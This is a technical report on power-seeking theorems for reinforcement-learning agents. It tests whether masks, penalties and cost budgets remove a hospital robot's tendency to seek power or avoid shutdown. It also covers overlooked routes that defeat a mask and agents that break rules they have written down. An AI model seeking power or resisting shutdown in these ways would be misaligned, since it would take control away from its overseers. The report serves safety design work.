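A designer can use the theorems that Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 to check whether a masked agent still has an incentive to gain power through its permitted actions. The check needs no training runs, because the theorems' conditions concern only which states the agent can reach and how it can reach them.

### What "most" means

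Any action can be optimal for some reward function. "Stop" is the best choice for a robot that earns reward only while parked. To test whether agents tend to avoid stopping, we must therefore compare many reward functions, and the answer could depend on how much weight we give each one. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing weights by taking one reward function and permuting its rewards among the states. All the versions together form its orbit. If three states have rewards of 9, 6 and 4, the orbit contains six reward functions, one for each way of assigning the three numbers to the states.

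In their sense, action $a$ is optimal at least as often as action $b$ for most reward functions if every orbit $\mathcal{O}$ satisfies

$$\#\{R\in\mathcal{O}: a\text{ is optimal and } b \text{ is not}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R\in\mathcal{O}: b\text{ is optimal and } a\text{ is not}\}.$$

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". If two actions tie, the condition holds in both directions. An action can also beat another for most reward functions and still rarely be the best one available. In the seven-outcome example without a mask, "ordinary" beats "stop" in this sense because it is best for 2/7 of goals and "stop" is best for 1/7, but "ordinary" is still not the best action for most goals.

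The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions. The orbit of a distribution is the set of its permuted versions. If a distribution draws every state's reward independently from the same source, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has one member and the inequality holds for that distribution. The theorems then compare ordinary probabilities, like the shares in the example.

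### The two results a designer needs

Both results compare sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. For example, two wards contain a copy of one parking place, because swapping the parking place with either ward turns "end up parked" into "end up in that ward".

Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate. Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions that the agent can produce from state $s$ if it begins with action $a$, and suppose that $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_b$. Two conclusions follow, each with its own side condition:

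- Action $a$ leads to at least as much power as $b$, on average and for most reward distributions, if the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $b$.
- Action $a$ is optimal at least as often as $b$, for most reward functions, if the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $b$ only by beginning with one of those two actions or an exact duplicate of one.

The tendency is strict if $F_a$ also has an option outside the copy that is better than every other option available from $s$ under some reward function.

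Theorem 6.13 covers where an agent ends up when it cares only about its long-run average reward. Each option is now a list of the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. For a robot that parks for good, the share is 1 for the parking place and 0 elsewhere. Suppose one set of these options contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any state with the other options that could be uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions, the agent ends up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller. Because the theorem doesn't depend on what happens on the way, its conditions are easier to meet.

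### The proof by swapping

The case with "forbidden" masked, which leaves the parking place and two public wards, illustrates the proof. If the reward is 9 for the parking place, 6 for the first ward and 4 for the second, "stop" is best. Swapping the rewards of the parking place and the first ward makes "ordinary" best. The same swap turns every reward function that favours "stop" into one that favours "ordinary". It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. So at least as many reward functions favour "ordinary" as favour "stop".

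Two of the six arrangements of 9, 6 and 4 put the 9 on the parking place, and their partners put it on the first ward. The remaining two put it on the second ward, which makes the tendency strict.

The general argument takes one line. Let $V_A(R)$ be the value of the best option in set $A$ under reward function $R$, let set $B$ contain a copy of $A$, and let $\phi R$ be the reward function after the swap. If $A$ is better than $B$ under $R$, then

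$$V_B(\phi R)\;\ge\;V_A(R)\;>\;V_B(R)\;\ge\;V_A(\phi R),$$

so $B$ is better than $A$ after the swap. The first inequality holds because the copy inside $B$ is worth as much after the swap as $A$ was before it. The last holds because the copy is worth as much before the swap as $A$ is after it.

The side condition on other routes is there because a third action might also lead to the first ward and get there sooner. Moving the 9 to that ward could then make the third action, rather than "ordinary", the best one.

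### Why a mask stays within the theorems

Turner and colleagues allow any finite set of states and actions and any transition probabilities, but their model offers the same actions in every state, whereas a mask removes actions from particular states. To fit a mask into their model, we can give each forbidden action exactly the same effect as a permitted one instead of deleting it. If the forbidden action now parks the robot, the robot has two ways to park, and its set of visit distributions is the same as if the forbidden action did not exist. Proposition 6.9 explicitly allows duplicates. A shield that replaces rejected actions by a fixed rule already works this way. The construction requires at least one permitted action in every state, which a correct shield guarantees.

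The theorems therefore apply to a masked agent as they do to any other. The mask only changes which options are left to compare.

If a shield has a memory, the state may record how often the robot has tried the door. The theorems then treat "first ward, door never tried" and "first ward, door tried once" as different outcomes, and a goal could assign them different values. This can inflate the count of outcomes on one side. Unless the agent could plausibly care about the difference, the designer should list the two as one outcome and count by hand.

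The theorems also assume that the agent sees the full state and acts optimally. A later generalisation based on retargetability relaxes the optimality assumption and helps with penalised rewards.

### The test step by step

1. Draw the states and permitted actions as a graph. Delete the masked actions and every state that the agent can no longer reach. If a shield replaces a rejected action, draw an arrow to wherever the replacement leads. Include routes that nobody intended, such as the service lift behind the storeroom.
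2. Pick a choice and list what each action makes available. If the agent cares about the long-run average, list the final states or cycles where it can settle. If it discounts, list full visit distributions, including the states it passes through.
3. Look for a swap that turns every entry on one list into an entry on the other. A state may take part in only one swap. If outcomes are random, the probabilities have to match as well.
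4. Check the side conditions. In the long-run case, check also that the two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes, because otherwise the theorem predicts where the agent ends up but not which action it takes.
5. See whether the larger list has an entry left over that some goal would make uniquely best. If it does, there is a strict tendency towards that action. If each list contains a copy of the other, there is none.

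Step 4 rules out the detour environment from Turner and colleagues' appendix, because in that environment the action that leads to more power also gives access to everything the other action offers.

If the designer finds no swap in step 3, the agent may still tend to seek power. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, so the shares may be uneven even without a swap. In a small environment, the designer can calculate the shares directly.

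Discounting often causes step 3 to fail. Suppose parking takes one step, while reaching a public ward takes two because the robot passes through a junction. No swap of states can turn a one-step route into a two-step route, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. The tendency can even reverse. Suppose every state carries a penalty, each at least 100 times the next smaller one, and $\gamma=0.9$. "Ordinary" is then best only if the parking place is worse than both the junction and the better ward. There are 24 ways to assign four such penalties to the parking place, the junction and the two wards, and "stop" is best in 14 of them. This reversal can't happen in the running example, where junctions carry no reward and time doesn't matter. It also can't happen if parking takes two steps, because the proposition then applies at every discount rate.

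### The seven outcomes behind a mask

Without a mask, "forbidden" passes the test against "ordinary", as we can show by swapping the two junctions and swapping each public ward with a ward behind the door. Two wards behind the door are left unmatched, so the tendency is strict. Masking "forbidden" removes this comparison but leaves the one between "ordinary" and "stop", which Theorem 6.13 covers. The table, calculated for this report, compares four versions of the example.

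| Version | "Stop" best | "Ordinary" best | "Forbidden" best | Power at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 7/8 |
| "Forbidden" masked | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 3/4 |
| "Forbidden" and one public ward masked | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 2/3 |
| "Forbidden" masked, but the lift overlooked | 1/7 | 6/7 | – | 7/8 |

The mask on "forbidden" lowers the agent's power at the start from 7/8 to 3/4 and more than doubles the share of goals for which it parks. But the odds are still two to one in favour of "ordinary" over parking, because the mask doesn't affect how the three remaining outcomes compare. The junction also still offers more power than the parking place.

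Also masking one public ward removes the tendency. Each choice then leads to one outcome, so each list of outcomes contains a copy of the other, and each choice is best for half of all goals. The agent still chooses between two outcomes, so its power at the start is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for an agent with no choice.

A corollary in the 2021 paper extends this to any given final state. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward settles elsewhere, provided it could settle in at least one other state. With two or more alternatives, the tendency is strict. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where moving into a ghost leads only to the "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run options open. By this count, a mask can remove the tendency to avoid shutdown only if it leaves at most one other place to settle. If $n$ alternatives remain and the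 rewards for all the final states are drawn from the same distribution, shutdown is best for $1/(n+1)$ of reward functions. A hospital robot with 50 places to wait would choose to shut down for about 2% of goals. To remove the tendency, a mask would have to close at least 49 of those places, which would also make the robot useless.

A mask can create a power-seeking tendency where none existed. Suppose the robot can park in a dock or an alcove, or work in one of two wards. Parking and working are then equally likely to be best. If the designer masks the alcove because a parked robot would block the fire exit, working becomes best for two goals in three, so the robot is less likely to choose parking. A designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown should repeat the test after every addition to the mask, even additions unrelated to power.

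In the last row of the table, the overlooked lift cancels the whole reduction in power. How soon this matters depends on what the agent knows. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of power for agents that aren't optimal. It averages the value of the policy the agent would use for each goal. By that measure, a robot that acts at random has power 1/2 in the lift example. A robot that knows the building except for the lift has 3/4, and one that has found the lift has 7/8. A test in the first week of use could thus give the figure the designer wanted, but the figure could rise later if the robot finds the lift. The graph in step 1 should therefore include every route the agent could learn.

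### Permutations and the goals that designers choose

An orbit gives every permutation equal weight, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) develops the objection by distinguishing two readings of "most". If the claim is about one particular agent, the count of permutations is irrelevant, because the agent pursues its own reward function, not a permuted one. If the claim is about how agents might turn out, it assumes that a different design or environment could easily have produced a permuted goal. That assumption needs an argument about designers and training, which the theorems don't provide.

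This objection is right about forecasts, because the 2/3 in the table is not the probability that a real robot will choose "ordinary". But a comparison between constraints can use any weights the designer believes in. Suppose training gives the robot a goal that favours parking with probability 0.9, and otherwise each available outcome is equally likely to be best. Without a mask, the robot parks with probability 91.4%, takes the public corridor with 2.9% and goes through the forbidden door with 5.7%. With the mask, it parks with 93.3% and takes the corridor with 6.7%. The mask has the same effects as before, but they are a tenth of the size. A designer can estimate separately how reliable the training is, and use the count for the cases where it fails.

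In a 2026 paper, Thorstad goes further and denies that an agent with good values is merely lucky not to have permuted ones. Someone might prefer helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most permutations of that person's values would favour a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that the same holds for a capable system that learned its values in a reasonable, if imperfect, training environment.

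The argument is persuasive for outcomes that training covered, but a mask keeps some outcomes out of training. The robot never visits the wards behind the door, so it gets no reward there that could correct its preferences about them. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their agents in the strategy game μRTS, for example, the agents gave many invalid commands. Equal weights are therefore easier to defend when predicting what an agent would do if its mask failed than when predicting what it does while the mask works.

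Language models are a partial exception, because they learn about right and wrong from text. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. But an agent can know a rule and still break it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents often wrote down a rule before breaking it.

Thorstad's point that seeking power in this sense need not harm anyone also applies to the test. A masked robot that prefers the public corridor to its parking place meets every condition for a strict tendency without threatening anyone.

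### Options that power cannot rank

The theorems work when one option set contains a copy of another, but many pairs of options don't fit that pattern. Tarsney proves that further results can't close this gap completely. If we know only that an agent's goals favour no outcome in advance, rule out no set of values and are not indifferent to everything, then no complete ranking of situations by power can correctly predict, for every pair, which one the agent is more likely to choose.

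The proof compares two ways to influence which of three outcomes occurs. The first option lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. The second lets it boost one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with values of 1, 1 and 0, expects 1 from the veto and 4/5 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with values of 1, 0 and 0, expects 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. The option that most agents prefer therefore depends on which type is more common.

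The same thing happens in the masked example if the floor at the ordinary junction is slippery, so that the robot reaches the ward it chose with probability 0.9 and the other ward with probability 0.1. Parking is certain, so no swap turns it into one of the ward options, and step 3 fails. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 100 and 10,000 in some order, "ordinary" is best in four of the six arrangements. If they are worth −1, −100 and −10,000, "stop" is best in four of the six, because a 10% chance of −10,000 is worse than a certain −100. With a dry floor, "ordinary" is best in four of six in both cases. With a little randomness, which action is best in most arrangements depends on whether the agent mainly seeks a very good outcome or avoids a very bad one.

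Randomness also complicates step 5. In another of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, leaving the second unmatched. As Theorem 6.13 is worded, this leftover lottery should make the tendency strict. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second and down whenever it prefers the second, and these preferences are equally likely. The theorem's claim of strictness therefore seems to need a further condition. The weaker conclusion, "at least as often", is unaffected, and the problem can't arise when every option ends for certain in a single final state, as in the table above. When outcomes are random, a designer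 should calculate the shares instead of relying on a leftover entry.

Tarsney finds one case where the ranking problem matters much less. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do well by almost any goal, so almost any agent has some reason to want that position, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to get there. In a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power takes a lot of resources and rules out other desirable things, a general tendency towards power is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do. The prediction is therefore most reliable for the routes that a designer has most reason to mask, those that lead to very broad control. The designer will often need to know something about the agent's goals to predict how it will choose among the remaining options.

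## Testing a penalised or capped agent against the same theorems

The 2021 theorems extend easily to a masked agent, because a mask removes some of the agent's options without changing its reward. A cost budget keeps every option available but changes what the options are worth. A quick, valid argument extends the theorems to budgets too, but few designers would be interested in the question it applies to.

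### The quick argument

A penalised agent maximises task reward minus λ times cost, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) describes as a linear combination of rewards. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Lagrangian form of a cap an "equivalent unconstrained problem". Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every reward function over states, including any that a designer has already chosen. The penalised reward is a reward function, so a penalised agent should tend towards power just as an unpenalised one does.

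Costs often apply to actions, but the theorems assign rewards to states, so we first need to move the costs onto states. We can do this by adding an extra state for each pair of state and action. For example, choosing "drive through the door" first takes the robot to a state called "driving through the door", which carries the penalty. Every original step then becomes two, and the discount rate per step becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

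This is not enough for the theorem about long-run averages, because a one-time penalty has no effect on an average over an endless run. We have to subtract the penalty from the value of the final outcomes instead. In the seven-outcome example, each of the four outcomes behind the door is then worth its task value minus λ. If the robot could also reach one of those wards without the penalty, for example by the overlooked lift, we would need two copies of that ward, one with the penalty and one without.

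In the repaired argument, the highest of the seven penalised values lands behind the door in four out of seven permutations, so "forbidden" is best for 4/7 of the orbit. This is the same fraction as without a penalty, whether λ is 0.5 or 1,000.

### What the permutation moves

A result that doesn't depend on the size of the penalty can't be about the penalty's effect. If λ = 0.5, a parking place is worth 0.9, and the best ward behind the door is worth 0.6 before the penalty and 0.1 after it, the robot parks. The theorem swaps the two penalised values, so that parking is worth 0.1 and the ward is worth 0.9 after the penalty, and the robot goes through the door.

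The new numbers could reflect a change in the penalty or in the task reward. If the penalty changed, the designer now penalises parking by 0.5 and the storeroom not at all, so the robot faces a different constraint. If the task reward changed instead, the ward must be worth 1.4 before the penalty, and the robot has a goal that the example rules out, since task values there never exceed 1. At λ = 1,000, the ward would have to be worth 1,000.9.

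The designer instead wants to know how often an agent would go through the door if the cost function stays as written and only the task reward is uncertain. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations is especially strong here, because the designer deliberately put the penalty on the storeroom and was never close to putting it on the parking place.

### Holding the cost fixed

So let the permutation act on the task reward $u$ alone. Permuting the whole penalised reward gives

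$$\phi(u-\lambda c)=\phi u-\lambda\,\phi c.$$

If the permutation $\phi$ only swaps outcomes with equal costs, then $\phi c=c$, and the right-hand side is the penalised reward for the permuted task under the original cost function. The quick argument therefore answers the designer's question for these permutations. Parking and the two public wards all cost 0, so the swap that favoured "ordinary" over "stop" under a mask also works under any penalty.

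Entering a ward behind the door incurs a penalty and parking does not, so swapping their task values can fail to change the robot's choice. With the numbers above, the swap makes parking worth 0.6 and the ward worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the robot still parks, as it did before. In general, let $u_s$ be the task value of parking and $u_f$ that of the forbidden ward. Considering just these two outcomes, the robot parks before the swap if $u_s>u_f-\lambda$, and enters the ward after it only if $u_s-u_f>\lambda$. If the two values differ by less than λ, the robot parks both before and after the swap.

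The theorems cover every orbit, but here the result differs between orbits. If all seven task values lie within 0.5 of one another, a penalty of 0.5 keeps the robot out in every arrangement, and parking is best in one arrangement out of three. If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0, "forbidden" is best in four arrangements out of seven. So no statement about "most reward functions" holds in either direction, and a designer has to know roughly how much is at stake for the agent.

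The swap works if the costs are equal, and also if the outcomes it moves the agent towards cost less than the one it starts from. A designer who assigns a cost to time spent parked, perhaps to discourage idleness, therefore strengthens the robot's tendency towards "ordinary".

A designer can adapt the test for masks to costs by writing the total cost of reaching each outcome on the graph and accepting a swap only if the outcomes on the larger list cost no more than their partners on the smaller one. If costs rise along the way, as they do behind the door, the theorems are inconclusive and the designer has to calculate the result.

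### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) provides the precise tool for arguments of this kind. It drops the assumptions that the agent is optimal and that it has a reward function. It starts from any rule $f(X\mid\theta)$ that gives the probability of choosing something from a set $X$ when the rule's parameter, which might be a task reward, is $\theta$. The parameter comes from a set $\Theta$ of allowed parameters, and the orbit of $\theta$ inside $\Theta$ contains only the permuted versions of $\theta$ that are also allowed.

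Let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes and $B$ the larger. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, for each orbit, there are $n$ permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever the rule favours $A$, each permutation makes it favour $B$.
2. Each permuted parameter is still in $\Theta$.
3. Different permutations never produce the same parameter.

By the theorem, every orbit then contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof extends the earlier swapping argument by matching each parameter that favours $A$ with $n$ partners that favour $B$. The second condition ensures that the partners are allowed, and the third ensures that no partner is counted twice. The 2021 theorems are the case $n=1$. In the example, parking can trade values with either public ward, so $n=2$ and the two-to-one odds follow from the theorem.

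Which condition the quick argument fails depends on what we choose as the parameter. If the parameter is the penalised reward, $\Theta$ contains only the penalised rewards that some task reward between 0 and 1 could produce. Swapping parking with a forbidden ward can then lead outside $\Theta$, because the ward may need a task reward of 1.4, so the second condition fails. If the parameter is the task reward and the cost is built into the rule, every permutation is allowed, but the robot may still park after the swap, so the first condition fails.

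### A cap without a multiplier

The theorems are harder to apply to a cap than to a fixed penalty, because the cap's multiplier λ depends on the task. In the example, the right λ is the value of the best outcome behind the door minus the value of the best one elsewhere, or 0 if the difference is negative. If the best outcome is worth 0.8 behind the door and 0.9 elsewhere, λ is 0. If those values are swapped, λ is 0.1. So we can't convert the cap into a penalty once and then permute the task reward, because each permuted task would need its own conversion. Even the right multiplier doesn't single out the capped policy, as the earlier analysis of ties showed.

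Turner and Tadepalli's framework makes the conversion unnecessary. The rule can simply be "solve the CMDP for this task reward". To apply it, describe each option as a lottery, a list of probabilities for the seven outcomes. A budget of 0.1 permits exactly those lotteries that put at most 0.1 on the four outcomes behind the door. An optimum always lies at a corner of this set, and there are 15 corners:

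- three certain outcomes, namely parking and the two public wards;
- twelve mixtures, each with probability 0.9 of one of those three and 0.1 of one of the four wards behind the door.

Five corners use the parking place and ten use a public ward. Swapping parking with either public ward maps the five parking corners onto five of the other ten and leaves the set of 15 unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli prove that these symmetries are enough to give the two-to-one result for any rule that depends only on the expected values of the available lotteries. Maximising task reward under the cap is such a rule, because the cap only determines which lotteries are available.

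Swapping parking with a ward behind the door turns the lottery "certainly parked" into "certainly behind the door", which the cap doesn't permit. The swap therefore doesn't preserve the set of permitted lotteries, and the theorem gives no result for comparing "forbidden" with "stop". This is the same argument as for a fixed cost, but without λ.

### The figures

For the remaining comparison we can calculate directly. With a penalty λ between 0 and 1, "forbidden" is best if the best of four uniform values exceeds the best of the other three by more than λ. The probability is

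$$\int_{\lambda}^{1}4x^3\,(x-\lambda)^3\,dx,$$

where $4x^3$ is the density of the best of four values and $(x-\lambda)^3$ is the probability that the other three all lie below $x-\lambda$. The rest of the probability splits two to one between "ordinary" and "stop", by the symmetry above. The table, worked out here, gives the probability of each choice averaged over goals.

| Constraint | "Stop" | "Ordinary" | "Forbidden" | Average value at the start, after any penalty |
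|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 0.875 |
| λ = 0.1 | 20.2% | 40.4% | 39.4% | 0.827 |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.8% | 63.6% | 4.7% | 0.755 |
| λ = 1 or more, or a mask | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 0.750 |
| Cap of 0.1 | 31.4% | 62.9% | 5.7% | 0.763 |

Even a small penalty changes which choice is most often best. At about 0.1, "ordinary" overtakes "forbidden" as the most common best choice, and at about 0.21 "stop" overtakes "forbidden" too. But no penalty or budget changes the ratio of "ordinary" to "stop", because neither choice is penalised or uses any of the budget. Penalising the storeroom therefore raises the share of goals for which parking is best from 14% to about a third at most, however large the penalty.

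The row for the cap resembles the row for λ = 0.5, and a penalty of about 0.47 would match the cap's 5.7% average almost exactly. But under that penalty, about 6% of goals send the robot in every night, while under the cap, 57% of goals send it in one night in ten. The cap is better if a single visit is harmless but repeated visits are not. If any visit would be a disaster, the penalty is safer than the cap because fewer goals send the robot in, though a mask would be the sensible choice.

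The table averages probabilities because counting goals is misleading under a cap. In an orbit with seven different values, the robot is likelier to enter than to park in 8 out of every 21 arrangements. These are the ones where the best value is behind the door and a public ward is better than parking, so the robot enters with probability 0.1 and never parks. It is likelier to park in 7 out of every 21. By the theorem's definition of "favours", slightly more arrangements therefore favour "forbidden" than "stop", although the robot parks more than five times as often as it enters. The counts are the same for any budget above 0 and below 1/2, but at a budget of exactly zero they become 0 and 7.

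The last column can also mislead. If we subtract a penalty of 0.5 from the reward for each outcome behind the door, the power of the forbidden junction falls from 4/5 to 3/10, below the parking place's 1/2. But a robot there can still reach the same four wards, and if its goal turned out not to include the penalty, its power would be 4/5 as before. To judge what an agent could do if the penalty stopped working, the designer should calculate power from task rewards alone.

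### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of two-to-one result for many imperfect choosers, including agents that pick better options with higher probability, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, satisficers (which choose at random among all options above some threshold), and agents that minimise expected value. Cost-preserving swaps work for all of them, so the tendency towards "ordinary" over "stop" doesn't depend on the robot choosing well.

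Protection against "forbidden" does depend on it. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows four ways of choosing among the seven outcomes with a penalty of 0.5. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 0.2 after the penalty. In 0.2% of cases, no outcome qualifies.

| How the robot chooses | "Stop" | "Ordinary" | "Forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 31.8% | 63.6% | 4.7% |
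| Any acceptable outcome | 23.3% | 46.5% | 30.0% |
| Any outcome at random | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Worst outcome | 0.5% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The satisficer enters the storeroom for six times as many goals as the optimiser, although it is often proposed as a milder kind of agent. A penalty only works through the agent's preference for better outcomes, so it weakens as that preference weakens. The last row shows what a sign error in the reward would produce. With a mask, the third column would be zero in every row. A cap falls between a penalty and a mask. If something outside the agent restricts it to the permitted lotteries, it enters the storeroom with probability at most 0.1 even when it chooses at random. A cap that the agent only learned during training doesn't guarantee this.

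"At random" in the table means that the robot chooses a destination at random and then goes there competently. A robot that instead picks its first action at random takes each of the three choices a third of the time, no matter how many wards lie beyond each one. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two cases to driving to a random place and turning a steering wheel at random. They consider agents less worrying, and also less useful, if designers can retarget only their immediate actions.

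For trained agents, the rule $f$ is the whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. Whether that process is retargetable depends on what it can discover. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and rare rewards. The early deep-learning algorithm DQN doesn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards elsewhere can't make it leave. They compare this with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and is rewarded at the end of the game for the items it holds, with a different positive weight for each. This algorithm stays in the first room only if the key there is worth more than the sword outside, and in that case swapping the two weights makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable because they find more of what is available.

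A penalty interferes with this discovery, which can make the agent look safer in tests than it is. At λ = 0.5, a robot that has found only one of the four wards behind the door would enter for 1.6% of goals. Once it knows all four, it would enter for 4.7%, with the same penalty and no change in its goal. In this example, a penalty of at least 1 avoids the problem, as does a mask.

The symmetry between parking and the public wards won't be exact in training either. If the parking place is one step away and the wards are ten, a weak learner may find only the parking place and settle there for almost any task reward. A designer can check this in a simulator by training an agent on one task reward, swapping the values of the parking place and a ward, and training again. If the second agent still parks, the training process isn't retargetable in that direction yet, and the two-to-one figure overstates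 the present tendency, though this may change with a better algorithm.

### When the penalty is part of what the agent learned

Everything since the quick argument assumes that the cost function stays fixed. This assumption holds if a program computes the cost while the agent operates and the agent plans against it. It may not hold for an agent that trained on the penalised reward, learned some goal of its own, and then enters an environment it has never seen.

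In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to trained agents. They consider all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that it learned one of these at random. Rewards for states that never came up in training can be permuted without conflicting with the training data. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or go on to $n$ new states that it could keep revisiting. They prove that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions compatible with its training make it avoid shutdown.

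For example, suppose a robot trained under a heavy penalty for entering the drug storeroom moves to a new wing with an off switch and four rooms, one of which is another drug store. Training fixed the penalty for the old storeroom but left open which of the new rooms, if any, it applies to. Permutations that move the penalty between rooms made no sense as a description of the designer's choice, but they are a fair description of what the robot might have learned. If the theorem's conditions hold, at least four in five of the goals compatible with its training make the robot avoid shutdown, and nothing singles out the new drug store as the room to avoid.

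Krakovna and Kramar assume strong conditions. One is that every reward is non-negative, which excludes many penalised agents. In their model the agent collects the shutdown reward once but a revisited state's reward on every visit, so negative rewards reverse the argument. Suppose a robot has learned to assign −0.1 per step to each of the four unfamiliar rooms and −0.2 to shutdown. If it gives future rewards enough weight, it does best to shut down, and swapping the two values makes shutdown even more favourable. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return to any state it knew from training, that it cares enough about the future, and that training picks among the compatible goals at random.

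The last assumption is the weakest for a system that can recognise a drug store. Such a system might well carry the penalty over to the new room, as Thorstad's argument about learned values would suggest. A designer can avoid relying on this by computing the cost from a description of the place ("any room that stores drugs") and enforcing it during operation. The cost function then stays fixed in the new wing too, provided the description is accurate there.

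## Whether unused budget is a resource worth keeping

A mask leaves the agent with nothing to save, but a budget might give it an unused allowance worth keeping. Suppose the hospital robot may scrape one door frame a week and has scraped none by Thursday. How the designer built the limit determines whether the robot has a reason to protect that allowance.

With a fixed penalty λ per unit of cost, the robot has no unused budget to protect. A scrape on Thursday lowers its total score by λ, whether it has already scraped no door frames or ten.

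With a cap on expected cost, the solution to the CMDP determines before the run starts how often the agent incurs each cost. The agent can follow that plan without keeping a running total of its costs, so a lucky start to the week with no scrapes doesn't allow it to incur extra cost later.

With a per-run cap, the agent has to track how much it has already spent. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, like the battery charge, and the agent can have reasons to conserve it.

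### A gain of 3 now or 10 later

A small example, worked out for this report, shows how the three designs differ. An agent has a budget of 1. It can take an action now that costs 1 and earns a reward of 3. Later, with probability 0.5, it can take an action that costs 1 and earns 10. Nothing else earns reward, and there is no discounting.

Under a per-run cap, the agent has budget for only one of the two. Waiting is worth $0.5\times10=5$ on average, more than the 3 it could take now, so it saves its budget. If the later chance has a probability of only 0.2, waiting is worth 2 and the agent spends at once. The two choices are worth the same when the probability is 0.3.

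Under an expected-cost cap, let $x$ be the probability that the agent takes the 3, and $y$ the probability that it takes the 10 when it can. It maximises $3x+5y$ subject to $x+0.5y\le1$. Each unit of cost yields 10 later but only 3 now, so the agent always takes the 10 when it can, which uses half the budget on average. The other half lets it take the 3 half the time, for an average reward of 6.5. The agent would use any extra budget to take the 3 more often, so the marginal value of budget is λ = 3. In a quarter of runs it takes both and incurs a cost of 2, which a per-run cap would forbid.

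The next table also includes two fixed prices, and shows how behaviour changes with the probability $p$ of the later chance.

| Constraint | Takes the 3, p = 0.2 | Takes the 10 if offered, p = 0.2 | Takes the 3, p = 0.5 | Takes the 10 if offered, p = 0.5 | Average task reward, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 2 | Always | Always | Always | Always | 8 |
| Price of 4 | Never | Always | Never | Always | 5 |
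| Expected-cost cap of 1 | 80% | Always | 50% | Always | 6.5 |
| Per-run cap of 1 | Always | Never | Never | Always | 5 |

At $p=0.5$, an agent facing a price of 4 behaves exactly like one that is saving under a per-run cap, and both decline the 3. As the later chance becomes less likely, the agent with the per-run cap starts taking the 3, while the agent with the fixed price still declines it. The agent with the expected-cost cap also adjusts to $p$, but taking the 3 never prevents it from taking the 10.

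In general, let $V(s,k)$ be the best average reward from state $s$ with $k$ left to spend. If a costly action leads to the same next state $s'$ as a free one, the agent should pay a cost $c$ only if the immediate gain is at least

$$V(s',k)-V(s',k-c),$$

which is what the spent budget would have earned later. In the example this is 5 when $p=0.5$ and 2 when $p=0.2$. A per-run cap therefore puts a price on cost too, but this price depends on what lies ahead and how much is left, whereas λ stays the same throughout the run.

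### More budget never lowers power

Suppose costs are never negative and the total cost must stay within the remaining budget $k$ on every run. Let $V^*_R(s,k)$ be the optimal value from state $s$ under a reward function $R$ on the original states, meaning that $R$ doesn't depend on the remaining budget. Now give the agent a larger budget $k'$. Every policy that stays within $k$ on every run also stays within $k'$, since the agent can simply ignore the extra. The maximum over a larger set of policies can't be lower, so

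$$V^*_R(s,k')\ge V^*_R(s,k)\quad\text{for every } R.$$

Any policy that meets a smaller cap also meets a larger one. Power averages $V^*_R-R(s)$ over reward functions, and $R(s)$ doesn't depend on the budget, so power never falls as the remaining budget rises, provided some policy meets the smaller cap. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use the same inclusion to prove that a policy that is safe with a given budget is safe with any larger one. Because costs are never negative, the remaining budget never rises during a run, so an agent that incurs costs on the way to a state has no more power there than one that reaches it without incurring any.

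The restriction to the original states matters because rewards could otherwise depend on the remaining budget. A goal such as "finish with nothing left" would then favour a smaller budget. Such rewards could also inflate power by splitting each outcome into several, as a shield's memory can.

More budget doesn't always raise power. In the seven-outcome example with a per-run cap, power at the start is 3/4 for any budget below 1 and 7/8 for any budget of 1 or more. At the ordinary junction, the remaining budget doesn't affect power, because nothing beyond the junction has a cost.

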